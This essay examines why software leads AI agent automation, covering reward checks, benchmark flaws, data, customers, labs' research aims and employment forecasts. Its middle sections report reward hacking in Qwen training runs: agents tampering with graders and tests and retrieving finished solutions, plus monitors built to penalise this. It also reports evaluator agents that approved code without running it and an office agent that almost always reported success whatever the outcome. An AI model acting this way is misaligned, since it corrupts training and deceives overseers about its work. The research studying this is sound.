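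The paper judges a check by whether it is cheap enough for training, reflects what the user wants, and holds up against a model that is learning to exploit it. Most existing checks meet two of these criteria. Tests are cheap and fairly hard to exploit, but they cover only a small part of what the user wants. A language model can judge more of it cheaply, but a stronger model can learn to fool the judge. Human experts can judge what the user wants and are hard to fool, but they are too slow and expensive. The Qwen team tried four kinds of reward, each for a different kind of software work.

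**Tests** graded bug fixes and similar changes to existing projects. Some tasks were faulty. Their descriptions were only a few words long or referred to a private Slack discussion, or their tests required solutions to repeat a typing error from the original code. The team built an agent to screen out such tasks. Judged against human labels, it was better at detecting unclear descriptions than mismatches between descriptions and tests. Training on the screened tasks improved results on two benchmarks and left them about the same on a third.

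**An interactive judge** graded websites, which can run without errors and still look terrible. The team first had a language model score screenshots and source code against a checklist averaging 26 items. When such judges supplied the reward, the model being trained learned to raise its score by writing longer and longer code. For the interactive judge, a program clicked, scrolled and filled in forms in a live browser, and a model then scored the recording. Training with this judge gave better results without the growth in code length.

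**User feedback** came from senior engineers at the company who used a coding assistant in their daily work. A language model labelled their replies positive, negative or neutral. Excluding opening requests, 20.0% of replies were negative and only 3.5% were positive, since people usually move on to the next request when the work is fine. Ordinary training on these conversations gave a 14.8% success rate on an internal benchmark. A method that also pushed the model away from responses that drew complaints reached 28.1%.

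An evaluating agent graded whole programs that a model had written from a description. Early versions of the agent sometimes approved code without running it, fixed bugs in the programs before grading them, or explained away test failures. More detailed instructions improved the grading up to a point, but further rules made it worse. With the best instructions, an evaluator running on Claude Opus 4.7 picked the best of up to four versions of a program in 70.4% of cases. The Qwen team determined which version was best by running the original projects' test suites.

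These experiments show that checkability can explain only part of software's lead. The explanation applies most directly to bug fixes and features with clearly defined behaviour. For a website's design or a program built from a loose description, the reward depends on ratings from users or another model, much as it would for a report or a presentation.

### Faulty tests in the benchmarks

Tests can be unreliable even when experts have reviewed them. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 real problems, taken from open-source Python projects and screened for fairness by human reviewers. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit and said the benchmark was no longer a useful measure of coding ability. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*, OpenAI examined 138 problems that models often failed to solve and found that at least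 59.4% had faulty tests that rejected correct solutions. The audit also found that leading models had seen some of the problems during training.

OpenAI chose problems that models did badly on, so the 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole set, but it still amounts to about 82 problems, or 16% of the 500. A model that solves nearly all 500 must be passing tests that reject some correct solutions, perhaps because it remembers the original fix. The Qwen team also found that faulty tasks in SWE-ReBench, another collection of software tasks, were much more common among those that one of its models never solved. A task that looks difficult may therefore be faulty.

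Tests can also accept wrong fixes. Ye and colleagues cite PatchDiff, a study that documented such cases in SWE-bench. They add that SWE-bench Pro, a newer benchmark, discusses gaps in the task descriptions and overly strict tests.

Such faults distort a score in a benchmark, but in training they change the model. If a test rejects a correct solution in the group of eight attempts above, that solution gets a negative advantage and the model becomes less likely to produce it.

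### How imperfect checks teach reward hacking

Reward hacking means passing the check in a way its designers did not intend, without doing the task. A model can learn it without any prior tendency to cheat. Suppose a task is too hard for the current model, and one of eight attempts passes because the agent found the published fix on the internet and copied it. That attempt gets an advantage of +2.65, and the seven honest attempts, which failed, get −0.38 each. The training program then makes the agent more likely to search for published fixes on other tasks too. Because rare successes get the largest advantages, training reinforces cheating most strongly on tasks the model can't yet solve honestly.

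The Qwen team looked for such behaviour in training attempts by one of its smaller models. The team had already removed later changes from the project histories and cut off internet access for tasks that didn't need it.

| Behaviour | Share of attempts | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| All attempts | 100% | 60.0% |
| Fitting the code to the visible tests | 30.0% | 51.6% |
| Searching the project's history | 21.1% | 56.6% |
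| Tampering with the grading program | 8.3% | 41.5% |
| Looking up a fix elsewhere | 7.0% | 61.7% |
| Retrieving the finished solution | 4.3% | 72.3% |
| Tampering with the tests | 3.7% | 47.3% |

Tampering was fairly common, but attempts that involved it passed less often than average, which suggests that the team's precautions had removed much of the benefit. Retrieving the finished solution still helped. But the pass rates don't isolate the effect of each behaviour, because agents may tamper mainly on tasks they would have failed anyway.

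The team then trained the model with and without a monitor that read the full record of each attempt. When the record matched a known shortcut, such as opening the page with the original fix, the monitor reduced the reward. After each stage of training, an agent reviewed new attempts and added recurring tricks to the list of known shortcuts.

Without the monitor, an average of 28.57% of attempts on three benchmarks passed using a shortcut. With it, 0.56% did. The share that passed without a shortcut rose from 40.22% to 60.53%. The total pass rate still fell from about 69% to 61%, so a company that looked only at that rate would have kept the worse model.

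The 0.56% figure is probably too low, because the same kind of monitor that reduced rewards during training also counted the shortcuts afterwards. A model can learn to avoid the shortcuts on the monitor's list while finding others that aren't on it. Some of the behaviour on the list would be reasonable outside training. For example, a developer who finds that someone has already fixed a bug should usually use that fix. In training this counts as a shortcut because the model gets credit for a repair without practising how to make one. A later section describes other shortcuts that have caused harm in real systems.

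### Whether imperfect checks are good enough

*The Verification Horizon* calls reward hacking an inevitable consequence of sustained training towards an imperfect objective. Defenders of the first explanation can accept this and still hold that software leads because it can be checked by machine. Training can work with an imperfect check as long as good solutions pass it more often than bad ones, and developers can improve the check when they find a fault.

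The experiments give this reply some support. The monitor reduced detected shortcuts and also increased honest successes. Better checks helped more than additional tasks in Ye and colleagues' experiment, where 3,000 filtered tasks produced a better model than about 8,000 unfiltered ones on all three benchmarks they compared.

For this explanation to hold, software only needs better checks than other fields have, and a faulty test suite may still be more informative than a model's opinion of an essay. The Qwen team argues that no fixed reward stays useful as models improve, so maintaining this advantage takes continuing work. O'Reilly's article warns that verification might even be harder than training the models.

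Checkability explains less about why people use agents for software so much more than for other checkable work. Wei notes that anyone with the answer key can trivially check a solution to a competition maths problem, and Dubach, in *Karpathy's Software 3.0 Playbook*, lists both maths and code as things models can be "freakishly good" at. Yet mathematics wasn't among the fields that ranked next after software in Anthropic's sample of tool calls. Companies have far more software to build and repair than maths problems to solve, so demand must account for part of software's lead.

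## The second explanation: data, customers and the laboratories' own needs

Checks can't be the only reason software leads, because if they were, people would use agents for mathematics about as much as for software. The second explanation concerns who builds agents, who buys them, and what material the builders already had. It is compatible with the first, and David Rein, a researcher at the AI evaluation organisation METR, gives both in AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons*, a podcast interview recorded in September 2025. He says that software is easier to grade automatically and that AI developers have focused on it much more. He also accepts that AI systems are worse at other work partly because developers have focused on it less.

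### Public code and its history

Developers have put a huge amount of code online, often with a record of how it was written. A project on GitHub may include the original bug report, the argument over its cause, the lines that changed and the reviewer's objections. Published novels rarely come with their drafts and the editor's comments. A model trained on public code can therefore learn how people did the work as well as what they produced.

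The training tasks in the previous section came from this material, but those experiments don't show how much worse coding agents would be with, say, a tenth of the public code.

AI companies can buy some of the data they lack. In *AI 2027* (2025), a detailed fictional forecast by Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, the leading AI company pays billions of dollars for people to record themselves doing long tasks. If real companies can buy such records for accounting or law, public code gave software a head start but not a permanent advantage. Medical and legal files would be harder to buy because most are confidential.

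### Work in text and commands

Developers spend much of their day reading text, writing text and running commands, and a language model in a harness can do all three. The SWE-agent experiment showed that commands written for the model help further.

An agent that books flights has to use web pages designed for people. Kokotajlo and colleagues predicted that in mid-2025 personal assistants, which order food or add up a budget, would struggle to find users while coding agents began to change programming. In September 2025, Rein said that models could solve olympiad mathematics problems but often failed at tasks only slightly harder than booking a flight. Agents have improved a lot since, so the difficulty of using such pages explains software's early lead better than its current one.

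It also doesn't single software out, because contracts, translations and insurance claims are text too.

### Developers as makers and first users

People who build a coding agent can try it on their own work right away, see where it fails and change it, but a team that builds an agent for lawyers has to find lawyers who will test it and explain what it got wrong.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) shows how heavily the company uses its own product. At the start of 2026, the median member of its research organisation used coding agents only modestly. By mid-August, the median member used more than $600 worth of model output a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers, and the top tenth used more than $7,000. Agents in the research organisation now do 3.1 eight-hour days of work for every day of human work.

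The complaints that heavy use generates can make an agent better, though heavy use alone does not. The Qwen team found this when it trained a model on feedback from its company's own engineers. A company could collect the same kind of feedback from accountants, but it would take longer to arrange.

Software's visible lead may also come partly from researchers having measured it more. Rein mentions that METR's staff are software engineers when he explains why they find software easier to measure. METR also chose software because it worries about the risks of AI systems that are good at programming, hacking and AI research.

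### Customers, wages and licences

Coding agents have customers in every industry. *Why AI hasn’t replaced software engineers, and won’t* points out that most software engineers work in-house at companies outside the software industry. A bank and a car maker can buy the same coding agent, while a tool that drafts patents has far fewer possible buyers.

The revenue figures fit this, though the ones for coding are poorly sourced. Inter Capital, an investment site, puts Claude Code's annualised revenue (recent revenue scaled up to a full year) at $1 billion in November 2025 and $2.5 billion in February 2026, but names no source. PitchBook (2026), a financial data company, also gives $2.5 billion and credits Claude Code with 54% of "enterprise coding". AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* describes a survey of 495 decision-makers at US companies that gives the same percentage, but for Anthropic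 as a whole. The survey was run by Menlo Ventures, an investment firm that has invested in Anthropic.

Anthropic's total revenue is better documented. According to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus*, the company reported $16.29 billion for the first half of 2026. Claude Code's $2.5 billion a year is about $208 million a month, or 8% of average monthly revenue in that half-year. Its share in February was probably higher, because total revenue was growing quickly and had not yet reached that average. Coding as a whole earns Anthropic more than Claude Code alone, because other companies sell coding tools that run on Claude. The Next Web's *Anthropic files confidentially for an IPO, potentially beating OpenAI to Wall Street* attributes the company's growth mainly to business demand for coding. Brookhart, Huang and Patel (2026), in *Anthropic 3Q26 Profit Over $1B*, also link its commercial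 success to Claude Code.

Revenue can explain why companies kept improving coding agents, but not why the agents became good enough to sell in the first place. Anthropic's customers mostly pay by usage, so an agent that makes hundreds of tool calls brings in more than a chatbot that answers one question. This gives the company another reason to favour coding.

High wages make each saved hour worth more. An agent that costs $300 a month would pay for itself by saving three hours a month for an employee who costs $100 an hour, or 12 hours for one who costs $25. But wages can't be decisive, because many lawyers and doctors cost at least as much as developers. The work that agents do best also isn't the best-paid part of software. *Why AI hasn’t replaced software engineers, and won’t* notes that US statistics separate programmers, who mainly write code, from software engineers, who also decide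 what to build and are responsible for the result. Programmers earn much less, and their number was already shrinking before coding agents appeared.

The same essay says software has "very few regulatory barriers". Anyone can write a program and put it online, except in special cases such as software for aircraft or medical devices. Lawyers and doctors need a licence, which they can lose over a bad mistake. A company can therefore start using a coding agent without a regulator's approval, though it is still responsible for software that fails.

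### The laboratories' own research

AI companies also want coding agents for their own work. *AI 2027* gives the fullest version of this argument. Its fictional company, OpenBrain, is racing American and Chinese rivals, so it concentrates on AI that can speed up AI research by automating it. By early 2026 in the story, OpenBrain is improving its training methods 1.5 times as fast as it would without AI.

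Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and his co-authors published this prediction in April 2025, and software has indeed led. But that doesn't show that their reason was right. In a footnote, they give three reasons why OpenBrain's model is so good at AI research: the company prioritized these skills, it could train on its own large code bases, and coding is "an easy domain for procedural feedback", which is the first explanation again.

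The real companies have since stated similar aims. OpenAI wants an automated AI researcher, working under human supervision, by March 2028. It says it has already built a "research intern", a system that can do well-defined research tasks, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. *OpenAI is throwing everything into building a fully automated researcher* (Heaven, 2026) reports that the company calls this goal its "North Star". A summary of the same article describes Codex as an early version of the researcher. One reason OpenAI gives for the goal is that automated researchers could help make more capable systems safe, but it says it doesn't yet know how to let AI improve itself all the way without losing control.

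Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, says that the company is delegating a growing share of AI development to AI, and that a system able to build its own successor is possible but not inevitable. It gives no date for such a system. The company's filing to sell shares seems to go further. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reads the core business plan as "closing the loop", meaning AI that improves itself, and says Anthropic claims it will otherwise lose to its rivals. Anthropic wrote the filing for investors, so the company had reason to dwell on competition.

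A company that wants faster AI research has to automate coding early, because so much of the research is coding. In January 2026, OpenAI's researchers used coding agents most for writing research and infrastructure code. By August, they were also using agents much more for technical help and for monitoring experiments. A later section examines whether AI research has sped up.

The timing weakens this account. OpenAI announced its target in the fall of 2025, months after it launched its coding agent, and Anthropic described its own progress later still. Both companies may have made automated research a goal partly because coding agents were already working. Their statements are therefore good evidence of why they invest in coding now, but much weaker evidence of why coding agents first succeeded.

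### Where the explanations predict different things

For software itself, both explanations predict a lead. Other fields separate them better.

| Kind of work | Prediction from checkability | Prediction from data, customers and laboratories' needs | What has happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Very capable AI | Little use, because few people pay for it | Very capable AI, little use |
| Law and medicine | Weak agents | Heavy investment, held back by licences and confidential files | Low share of agent use |
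| Sales | Weak agents | Wide use, since there are many buyers and no licences | At most a few percent of tool calls |
| Data analysis | Good at writing scripts, less reliable on conclusions | Nearly as strong as software | At most a few percent of tool calls |
| Chip design | Strong wherever simulation can test the design | Held back by secret designs | Unclear |
| Choosing what AI research to do | Slow progress | Fast progress, because laboratories want it | People still decide |

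In mathematics, checkability correctly predicts how good the models are, and demand correctly predicts how much people use them. But mathematics also has many public problems with worked solutions, so the models' skill at it can't show that checks would be enough without data.

Law and medicine do little to distinguish the two explanations, because both predict that automation will lag there. A comparison within Anthropic is more informative about licences. Contracts per legal employee rose more than deals per salesperson, although lawyers need a licence and salespeople don't. If licences were the main obstacle, sales should have gained more. A licence usually restricts who may take responsibility for a document, not who drafts it, so Claude can write a contract for a lawyer to check. However, contracts and deals aren't comparable units, and a deal also depends on the customer agreeing.

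Data analysis shares many of software's advantages. Analysts work with code, many are well paid, and few need a licence. One task Rein describes is writing a script of 20 or 30 lines that processes a small table, and he estimates that models could do such tasks by about 2023. An analyst can check the script's output quickly, but it is much harder to check whether sales fell because of new prices or bad weather. The small share of tool calls that go to business intelligence fits the first explanation better than the second. However, some analysis may have been counted as software engineering because it involves code.

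Chip design could be the best test of how much public data matters. Engineers write chip designs in special programming languages and simulate them before manufacture, so agents can get quick feedback, but companies keep most commercial designs secret. Because of that secrecy, there are also few public results on whole commercial designs, and the case doesn't yet favour either side.

AI research offers the most informative comparison, because the laboratories do both checkable and uncheckable work there, with the same staff, the same motive and no licensing rules in either case. Anthropic regularly asks its models to speed up a small training program without failing fixed correctness checks. The average speedup rose from about 3 times in May 2025 to about 52 times in April 2026. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to reach 4 times. But Anthropic says that large gaps remain when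 Claude has to choose goals. OpenAI would like an automated researcher, but high-level planning makes up a minimal share of what coding agents write for its researchers.

Some of this gap reflects choice, since OpenAI says that people still set its research priorities. A plan also takes fewer words than a program. Models' judgement has improved even where it can't be checked quickly. Anthropic selected 129 moments when a researcher had gone in an unhelpful direction and asked its models what they would do next. A separate Claude, which could see how the session ended, preferred the model's suggestion in 51% of cases for the best model of November 2025 and in 64% for the best model of April 2026. The researcher had chosen badly in all these cases, so the models don't necessarily have better judgement than researchers overall. The rise still suggests that a lack of quick checks slows progress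 but doesn't stop it.

### Necessary factors and accelerators

To make an agent good at a kind of work, developers seem to need tasks for it to practise on and a way to tell good results from bad ones. Software and mathematics have both. The agent must also be able to reach the work through text or tools, but most office work meets that condition. Of the factors in this section, public code comes closest to being necessary, though a rich company could have paid for some of what it needed.

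Wide use requires customers as well. Mathematics shows that a capable model isn't enough, while sales shows that a large market isn't enough either.

The other factors seem to speed up automation rather than cause it. High wages make agents worth buying sooner, and the lack of licensing requirements removes a delay. Developers who use their own product find its faults faster, but other professions can supply feedback too. Coding agents would probably have been developed even if the laboratories had not wanted to automate their own research, since customers were willing to pay for them. That wish may matter more from now on, because it gives the companies a reason to keep improving coding agents beyond what their customers need.

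## Two views of what software's lead means for other work

People disagree about what software's lead in automation means for other work. Some expect agents to eventually take over most office work, as they have already taken over much of the work of writing code. Others expect agents to carry out more and more tasks while people still decide what to do and answer for the results. Both groups use software as their main evidence because agents have advanced furthest there.

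### Code as a way of doing other work

Approving an expense or ordering spare parts mostly means changing records in a program, which a script can often do too. An agent that writes its own scripts therefore doesn't need a separate tool for each office program, so a capable coding agent is close to a general office agent, at least in principle. Ivanov and colleagues report that people already use coding agents to prepare taxes and organise their notes, and that Anthropic renamed its Claude Code developer kit the "Agent SDK".

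They also cite two supporting experiments. In one, an agent that acted by running Python scripts had a 20% higher success rate on non-coding tasks than agents that made tool calls in fixed formats. In the other, adding code to a model's training text improved its reasoning in ordinary language by up to 8.2%.

To test the idea directly, Ivanov and colleagues built a fictional company inside Odoo, a program that businesses use to manage sales, stock, manufacturing and staff. They gave the agent a shell tool, a login for the company's database and examples of five kinds of record. The agent had to work out the rest of the system.

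In one task, one customer needs 40 office chairs within 7 days for at most $12,000, and another needs 30 within 10 days for at most $9,000. The agent has to fill both orders from stock or new production, keep a gross margin of at least 25% and spend as little as possible on supplies, without raising the list price. Afterwards, a separate program compares the database with a rubric that lists what the correct final state must contain. The program scores whether the agent met the constraints, found the best solution, linked related records and followed company policy.

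An agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.5 reliably scored above 80% on ten easy tasks, such as creating an order or choosing the cheapest supplier. As the tasks grew harder, its solutions first became needlessly expensive and then broke the constraints. GPT-5 planned as well or better but scored lower because it made more mistakes in its calls to Odoo.

Some of the failures had little to do with programming skill. When told to buy only from American suppliers, the agent ignored the field that gave each supplier's country and chose those with words like "American" or "Northern" in their names. In another task, it assumed that water-damaged circuit boards must be in a fridge. It searched for a fridge that didn't exist, then concluded that someone had thrown the boards away. It also split up an employee's holiday when the policy required consecutive days. It almost always reported success, whatever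 the outcome.

Ivanov and colleagues attribute this overconfidence to the feedback the agent received. Odoo returns an error if a script uses a wrong field name, but it accepts an order that breaks the company's purchasing policy. They suspect that training on code has taught models to treat a script that runs as a finished job. They didn't test this, but it fits the explanation that software leads because machines can check the work.

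The study covered only 20 scenarios and two models from 2025, and newer models would probably score higher. It is better evidence of the kinds of mistakes agents make in office work than of how often they make them now.

### Building checks for other fields

If missing feedback is the problem, developers could try to supply it with simulated workplaces like the fictional company. A program can reset the simulation after each attempt, run many copies at once and score the result automatically, so it meets Karpathy's three conditions for practice. Ivanov and colleagues used it only for testing, but an AI company could train agents in such a workplace with the same reinforcement learning it uses for code. For reports or presentations, where many results would be acceptable, a model could grade the work against a rubric, much as the Qwen team did with websites.

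Someone still has to write the rubric. For the chair orders, that is mostly calculation, but experts might disagree about the right way to negotiate with a supplier, and a simulated supplier only behaves in ways its designers thought of. Models can also learn to exploit a rubric, as they did in the Qwen team's first attempts to grade websites. Simulated workplaces therefore look promising for routine processes with clear rules, but much less so for decisions that depend on how other people react.

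### Automated research and current forecasts

Another argument for wide automation is that coding agents speed up AI research, which produces better models, which then do still more of the research. If this continues, AI systems might find ways to train models for work that nobody can check quickly. Automating software would then matter so much because it leads to the automation of everything else. Even so, a better training method wouldn't give an AI system a medical licence or access to a hospital's files.

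The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, makes the boldest detailed forecasts of this kind. In November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027. They define this roughly as the point where a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. The 2027 forecast assumes no substantial deliberate slowdown, although they want one.

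Their biggest reason was METR's estimate that Anthropic is now improving its models about twice as fast as before, which a later section examines. Their methods give dates from February 2027 to mid-2028. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive model had given less than a 4% chance that AI would speed up progress this much by November.

The group's forecasts have swung widely. In January 2026, The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’* reported that the group's updated model had moved autonomous coding from 2027 into the 2030s. By April, Kokotajlo had moved his median estimate for an "automated coder" earlier, from late 2029 to mid-2028 (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*).

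The forecasts swung partly because they relied heavily on time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human would take, that it completes at a stated success rate. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, acknowledge that it is unclear which time horizon would correspond to an automated coder, or whether any would. They have since added estimates based on how much AI speeds up engineers and on AI companies' revenue. It is reasonable to revise a forecast when new evidence comes in, but changes of several years within a few months suggest that the evidence leaves the dates quite uncertain.

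The milestones are also easy to misread. An automated coder exists once an AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. A company could reach that point and still keep every engineer, because the definition depends only on which loss would be worse.

Other forecasters mostly agree on the direction but not the speed. Observer's *Revisiting the AGI Timeline* (2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said at Davos in January that AI was 6 to 12 months from handling most software engineering from start to finish. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) says that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) within a year. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi Mowshowitz puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat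 below 50%. Mowshowitz, Cotra and the AI Futures Project all responded to the same METR report, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among three independent forecasts would be.

### Agents execute, people decide and deliver

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, expect much less disruption. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, they argued that AI is a transformative technology comparable to electricity or the internet, not something like a separate species. They applied this view to coding agents in June 2026, in *Why AI hasn’t replaced software engineers, and won’t*.

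They divide software work into three layers. Deciding means framing the problem, specifying what the software should do and planning it. Executing means designing and writing the code. Delivering means testing the result, integrating it into the rest of the system, maintaining it and taking responsibility for it. Developers switch between these layers throughout a project. They need a deep understanding of the code, the business and its surroundings to decide and deliver well.

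On this account, agents have compressed the middle layer and left the other two largely unchanged. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a study in which agents led to eight times as many lines of code but only 30% more releases. But the layers are less separate than this suggests. In the shop example, the agent reproduced the fault and tested its fix, which is part of delivering.

Narayanan and Kapoor accept that agents will make more decisions as they improve, but expect human judgement to shift to larger questions rather than disappear. Suppose agents become reliable at deciding how a shop's software should handle a customer without an id. Every competing shop can then get that decision cheaply, so it no longer gives anyone an advantage. The shop's staff can turn to a larger question, such as whether people should be able to order without an account. Since software keeps getting more complex, Narayanan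 and Kapoor see no limit to this process.

This shows that there will be further decisions to make, but not that people will make them better than AI will. If an agent also made better decisions about accounts, a shop that insisted on human judgement could lose customers to one that didn't.

Narayanan and Kapoor's argument about accountability doesn't depend on AI remaining worse than people. Today, a company that released important software without testing and understanding it would risk its own survival. Even if agents become reliable enough to remove that risk, society can choose to keep people accountable through norms, laws and policies. Liability law and industry-specific rules already do some of this. They compare the future engineer to a crane operator, who keeps control while the machine does the heavy lifting.

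Some critics reply that employers won't pay people to supervise agents if leaving the agents alone is cheaper. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that stories of agents deleting important databases spread because such carelessness is unusual. But they also say better data on poorly supervised agents is badly needed, so how unusual it is remains uncertain. In the crane comparison, one operator can replace many people who used to carry loads by hand, so accountability may guarantee that someone stays in charge without preserving many jobs.

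### Brooks on essential complexity

Narayanan and Kapoor find an early version of their argument in *No Silver Bullet*, an essay that the computer scientist Fred Brooks wrote 40 years ago. Brooks distinguished accidental complexity, which comes from the limits of current tools, from essential complexity, which comes from the problem itself. A clumsy programming language adds accidental complexity, and better tools can remove it. Working out exactly what the software should do is part of the essential complexity. In the shop example, somebody had to decide that an order without a customer id should fail, whatever programming language they used.

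Brooks concluded that tools which only reduce accidental complexity, including AI, wouldn't make programmers ten times as productive. Simple arithmetic shows why. If accidental work takes up a share *a* of a developer's time and a tool removes all of it, the developer becomes faster by a factor of

```
1 / (1 − a)
```

A tenfold gain would require *a* to be 90%. If coding takes up 9% to 61% of developers' time, the range Narayanan and Kapoor cite, removing all of it would make developers 1.1 to 2.6 times as fast. This is a rough guide, because some coding involves working out what the software should do, and agents also help with other tasks.

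The limit holds only if AI can't reduce the essential part. Agents may already reduce it a little, because they can easily produce trial versions that help people work out what they want.

### Employment of software engineers

If AI could replace software engineers, one might expect mass layoffs. Narayanan and Kapoor examined three large rounds of cuts in 2026 that company leaders or the press had linked to AI and found other causes:

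- Block, a financial technology company, cut 4,000 jobs. It had more than tripled its staff during the pandemic and was under financial pressure.
- Snap cut about 1,000 after an investor campaigned for lower costs. The cuts included 150 jobs in its augmented-reality division, rather than falling mainly on programmers across the company.
- Intuit cut 3,000, but its chief executive denied that AI had anything to do with it.

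They also cite a survey of more than 1,000 executives in which 21% had made large staff cuts in anticipation of AI, while only 2% had made them because of AI they had introduced.

This is good evidence against the claim that AI has already caused mass layoffs in software, but weaker evidence that AI hasn't reduced the need for engineers. As Narayanan and Kapoor themselves point out, layoffs are expensive and lose people who know how the company works, so employers can instead hire fewer people and wait for others to leave. Employment could therefore shrink without layoffs.

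The hiring estimate they cite comes from *AI and Coder Employment* (2026), by Crane and Soto, economists at the Federal Reserve. Crane and Soto grouped US occupations in which programming is an important skill, which make up about 3.7% of all employment. Employment in this group grew by about 4.9% a year before ChatGPT's release in November 2022 and by about 1% a year afterwards. In industries where more than a tenth of workers are coders, growth fell from about 6% to roughly zero.

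Coders might simply have worked in industries that were slowing down. To check this, Crane and Soto calculated how many coders there would have been if their share of each industry's workforce had stayed constant as the industry grew or shrank. Actual coder employment fell behind this figure. After this adjustment, they estimate that growth in coder employment is about 3 percentage points a year lower than before ChatGPT.

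That doesn't isolate the effect of coding agents. The slowdown began more than two years before most of them arrived as products, and anything else that affected coders in particular from late 2022 would look the same. Crane and Soto note that tasks within occupations may be changing in a way that overstates the effect. Narayanan and Kapoor add that the method misses self-employed people. A total can also hide differences by age. Crane and Soto cite a 2025 study by Brynjolfsson and colleagues, which found that young workers' employment fell relative to older workers' in the most exposed occupations.

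More recent signs are mixed. ITPro's *Marc Benioff thinks AI isn't quite ready to replace software engineers* reported in April 2026 that engineering vacancies had risen slightly over two years, but demand was still modest compared with before 2023. Benioff, who heads the software company Salesforce, had said in January 2025 that it might not hire any software engineers. Salesforce still has more than 15,000 engineers, and he now says their productivity has probably risen by more than 30%, though he wouldn't put the gain at 100%.

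The effect on engineering jobs depends partly on demand for software. If agents double each engineer's output, companies need to want twice as much software to keep the same number of engineers busy. Narayanan and Kapoor expect demand to grow enough to do this, and perhaps to create more jobs, because almost every kind of office work can use more software. Crane and Soto say theory alone can't settle the question.

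Narayanan and Kapoor infer that most other professions will be even safer than software development, because software has so few regulatory barriers. But demand in other fields could grow less when prices fall. Few people want to make twice as many calls to customer support just because each call costs less.

### How each side answers the other

Supporters of wide automation can reply that the division into layers describes only today's models, and that nothing about deciding means humans will always have to do it. Anthropic's models became better at suggesting the next step in research, although nobody could check their suggestions quickly. The "superhuman AI researcher" in the AI Futures forecast would also have to decide well, since a company would rely on it instead of human researchers.

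In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a keynote at a machine learning conference, Narayanan (2026) says the view of AI as a normal technology is correct "unless/until there's a discontinuity". A summary of the talk gives AI that improves itself as an example. His argument therefore doesn't rule out the forecast, which describes such a discontinuity.

Narayanan gives his best reply in a September 2026 note. He argues that delegating tasks to AI is not the same as automating them, that automating tasks does not automate the whole process, and that automating the process does not guarantee faster progress. He points to software as a precedent. By then, he says, AI was writing nearly all the code on many teams, without the explosion in software output or the obsolescence of engineers that many people had expected a year earlier.

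He expects the same in other fields. Agents would do any task that people understand well enough to specify, and people would do the essential but hard-to-define "interstitial" work between tasks. An example might be noticing that two teams are solving the same problem. He also values this human bottleneck because it gives people chances to keep control. A fully closed loop of AI improving AI could remove those chances, so he considers it a better target for regulation than computing power.

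The software precedent covers only about a year, and Narayanan says it is no guarantee. Companies have often needed time to reorganise around a new technology, so a modest effect so far does not rule out a much larger one later.

### Where the two views part

**How much work agents complete unaided.** The AI Futures Project expects the length of tasks that agents can finish to grow rapidly. In April, Kokotajlo and colleagues reported that Kokotajlo had lowered his estimate of the 80% time horizon an automated coder would need from three years to one. Ramez Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that data on real work inside OpenAI and Google shows much shorter tasks than such forecasts imply. He says OpenAI's internal time horizon at 80% success grew far more slowly from June to October than the forecasts predicted. Narayanan and Kapoor's view allows for longer time horizons,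 but they expect the gains to be mainly in execution.

The two views differ on whether more code will lead to more software. If wide automation is coming, the gap between code and releases should close as agents take over testing, review and maintenance. Narayanan and Kapoor expect the gap to last because they attribute it to human decisions and responsibility rather than to weak models.

**Whether the gains carry over to less checkable work.** People who expect wide automation think that simulated workplaces, rubrics and better general models will bring other fields up to software's level. Their opponents expect agents to keep depending on people wherever good results are hard to specify. Even within software, agents do much better on work that is easy to check. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* estimates that the 50% time horizon is around 20 times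 longer on easily checked software tasks than on METR's tasks, and two or three times shorter on ordinary internal tasks at AI companies than on METR's. Together, these rough estimates imply that the time horizon is 40 to 60 times longer on easily checked software tasks than on the companies' ordinary work.

**Whether AI speeds up its own development.** Lifland and colleagues expect automated research to make progress faster and faster. Narayanan doubts that making researchers more productive will necessarily speed up progress, because scientific progress has slowed by most measures even as individual researchers have become more productive. He also worries that researchers who all use similar models will come up with similar ideas. In *Iron Makes Iron*, Dean Ball, who works at OpenAI but writes in a personal capacity, distinguishes "weak recursion", where a technology helps to produce itself,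 from a stronger kind. Both sides accept that AI helps with AI research, but they disagree about whether each improvement makes the next one come sooner.

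## How much software work agents finish, and how much more software results

The two views lead to different estimates of how much work agents finish without help and how much more finished software companies get from it. For the first estimate, nearly everyone in the debate starts from METR's time horizons.

### How METR computes a time horizon

METR introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), using a success rate of 50%. Two statisticians at UC Berkeley, Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, describe the procedure:

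1. METR assembles a set of tasks. Version 1.1, from January 2026, has 228, mostly software work such as writing a function or training a classifier. Each comes with written instructions and a program that scores the result.
2. Software engineers attempt each task while METR times them, typically about four attempts per task. METR averages the times of the successful attempts with a geometric mean, which keeps one very slow attempt from dominating. The average is the task's human time. For 29% of the tasks METR had no valid measurement, for example because too few people succeeded, and used an expert's value.
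3. The model attempts each task several times with no human help, and the scoring program records each success or failure. METR ignores how long the model takes.
4. METR fits a curve that gives the model's chance of success for tasks of any human time. The time horizon is the point where the curve crosses 50%.

The curve has the form

```
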